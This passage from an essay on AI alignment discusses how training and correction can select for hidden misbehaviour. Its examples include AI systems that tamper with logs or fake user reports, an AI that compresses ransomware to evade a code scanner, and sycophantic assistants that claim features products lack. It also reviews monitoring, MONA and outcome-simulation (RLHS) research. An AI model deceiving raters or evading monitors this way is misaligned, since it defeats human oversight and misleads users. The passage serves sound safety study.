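Christiano agreed with much of this, including the value of short, well-defined tasks. He worried about what happens when developers correct the mistakes of a short-horizon system. In his example, a company trains an AI to write software. The company could judge the code without running it, or run it and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is far more informative, so competition pushes companies to do so. But this also rewards code that covers up trouble, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. Christiano expected small versions of this and didn't consider them a big deal. His "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques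 of the time.

The company discovers some of the tampering much later, perhaps because users stop returning, and trains the AI on those incidents as examples of what not to do. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may equally learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later catch. In the second case, a company that wanted help with a short task has created a system whose goals concern events months away. Christiano compared this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but misses the general rule.

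An invented example shows why more correction of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose training could produce a hundred systems. Ninety tamper whenever it benefits them within the hour, eight are honest, and two tamper only where nobody will ever find out. Penalties for tampering discovered late eliminate the ninety. Honest systems now make up 80% of those that remain, up from 8%, but the share of permanently hidden tamperers has also risen, from 2% to 20%. Further penalties leave these shares unchanged because the company gives both kinds of system the same labels. Whether late correction mostly teaches honesty therefore depends on how common honest systems were among the original candidates, which nobody knows.

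The advice assistant could go wrong in a milder way that doesn't require it to have a goal. Training on the failed cafés might make it franker with everyone, as the company hopes. Or it might become franker about cafés, whose outcomes the company tracks, but keep praising plans for marriages and friendships, whose outcomes the company doesn't track. The next audit of outcomes would show an improvement in either case.

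In an early reply, a commenter who was apparently Edelman objected that Christiano's scenario requires companies to ignore the danger he described. Even a superhuman system would have difficulty hiding all tampering, so people would notice some bad effects and become alarmed. Another commenter, leogao, answered that companies and governments had responded slowly to climate change despite decades of evidence. Edelman thought the cases differed because emissions mostly harm people other than the emitter, while a misaligned AI would harm the business using it, much like a dishonest accountant, which businesses take expensive steps to avoid. Leogao still expected much of the harm to fall on society, because companies would find it easier to make an AI appear safe than to make it safe.

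Christiano accepted that risky tampering would almost certainly hurt a company's profits. But he thought that if a problem became common enough to do that, companies could quickly make it disappear with a little more training, and that this could be the superficial kind of repair that worried him. He also thought well-organised developers could probably find out by experiment whether a system truly refrains from tampering, for example by giving it apparent opportunities to tamper.

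Edelman's reply is convincing about crude failures, and the speed of OpenAI's reversal supports it. It is less convincing about mild flattery, because most of the harm falls on the user. If the café fails, she loses her savings, while the developer already has her thumbs-up and may never hear from her again. The developer therefore has less reason to look for the problem than a business with a dishonest accountant does.

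In the same discussion, one of the essay's authors, apparently Barak, proposed giving separate AI systems opposing objectives, such as rewarding one for writing code with few bugs and another for finding bugs in it. Christiano agreed that developers would probably use AI systems to check one another, partly because they couldn't trust any of the systems. The advice company could likewise reward a second AI for pointing out empty praise. But someone has to decide which of the second AI's complaints are justified, and raters who don't mind compliments would reject many of the justified ones.

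### Weak antibiotics

The same danger exists when a check works immediately but misses some cases. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. They add that gradient descent, the usual method of training a model, generally needs less data than evolution, so resistance could appear sooner.

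Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays. A simple scanner of outgoing code catches it. If developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, training might teach the AI to compress the malicious code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They argue that an AI trained with MONA wouldn't learn this, because an overseer has no reason to think compressed code is more useful, even if she has never considered that compression might hide something.

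MONA would not protect the advice company in the same way. Suppose the company deducts points whenever a classifier detects effusive praise. The assistant could drop the word "brilliant" and not mention how little rent the user's savings would cover. It would avoid the penalty and keep the rater's goodwill within a single answer, so a short horizon gives the assistant no reason to stop. The booking filter that Williams and colleagues tried led to a similar substitution.

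The company can reduce the risk by keeping part of its reference set out of training. If the audit finds a bias, the company would change the raters' instructions or the mix of raters, then audit again with new items. This still selects somewhat for passing the audit, because the company keeps whichever remedy scores best. But a choice among ten remedies conveys at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), far less than thousands of labelled answers could, so an assistant can't learn much from it about evading an audit.

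Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to do more monitoring of the systems of early 2025, and they don't object to monitoring itself. They warn against relying on weak monitors as training signals where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. Bad advice about a café hardly meets that description, but a slow loss of the company's ability to recognise bad advice comes closer, because every later correction depends on that ability.

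### Showing raters what happens next

If raters knew how advice would turn out before they rated it, a company would have less to correct later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF depends on a rater's forecast of what will follow from an answer, and that the answer can make this forecast too optimistic. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does after receiving the advice and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this simulation before judging the answer.

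The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors needn't depend on what the assistant wrote, because the simulator can predict the outcome of buying a particular television without reading the assistant's description of it. The assistant can still influence which television the user buys, but praising a bad one no longer makes the outcome look better.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant that could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained small Llama models on immediate ratings from a simulated customer, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The models learned to claim features that products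 lacked. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and utility.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom talked to one of two trained assistants. They rated the assistant once after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
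|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before knowing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after knowing it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A good reference can make an audit both smaller and more accurate. Given the spread in ratings, a developer relying on immediate satisfaction would need about 6,200 people per assistant to detect a difference of 0.05 points, and would then choose the worse assistant. With ratings given after the outcome, about 25 people per assistant would be enough to find the better one.

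The effect on general sycophancy was much smaller. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 on a standard test where a lower score is better. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training with simulated outcomes lowered it to 0.667. The researchers had trained the model only on shopping, so any improvement elsewhere is encouraging, but this is weak evidence that simulated outcomes would stop an assistant from flattering users.

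Shopping also suits the method unusually well, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. Nobody can simulate a café's first year as confidently, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated processes will need more elaborate simulations. If the simulator overestimates how well cafés do, all fifty raters will see its forecast and make the same mistake. The assistant would have no incentive to cause that error, but training would still teach it to give advice that fits the error.

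Letting ratings depend on outcomes also weakens the protection of a short horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they based approval on a frozen model's loan decisions. But for an assistant that gives one short answer at a time, simulated outcomes seem worth the risk today. The assistant can mainly exploit a simulated customer's next decision, and the people in the shopping study were much better off. The risk is harder to justify for a system that works on a business plan for a week, because simulating the whole plan would reward any steps that led to a good outcome, including ones no overseer understood.

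The company could also use hindsight more cautiously, by showing outcomes only to the people who rate its reference set. The regular raters would still judge answers from forecasts, but the company could tell them how often they had been too optimistic about cafés, and they would presumably become stricter. Actual results would improve the ratings over time, but the assistant would still have no incentive to influence later ratings, because an answer's reward in training would never depend on what the raters learned afterwards.
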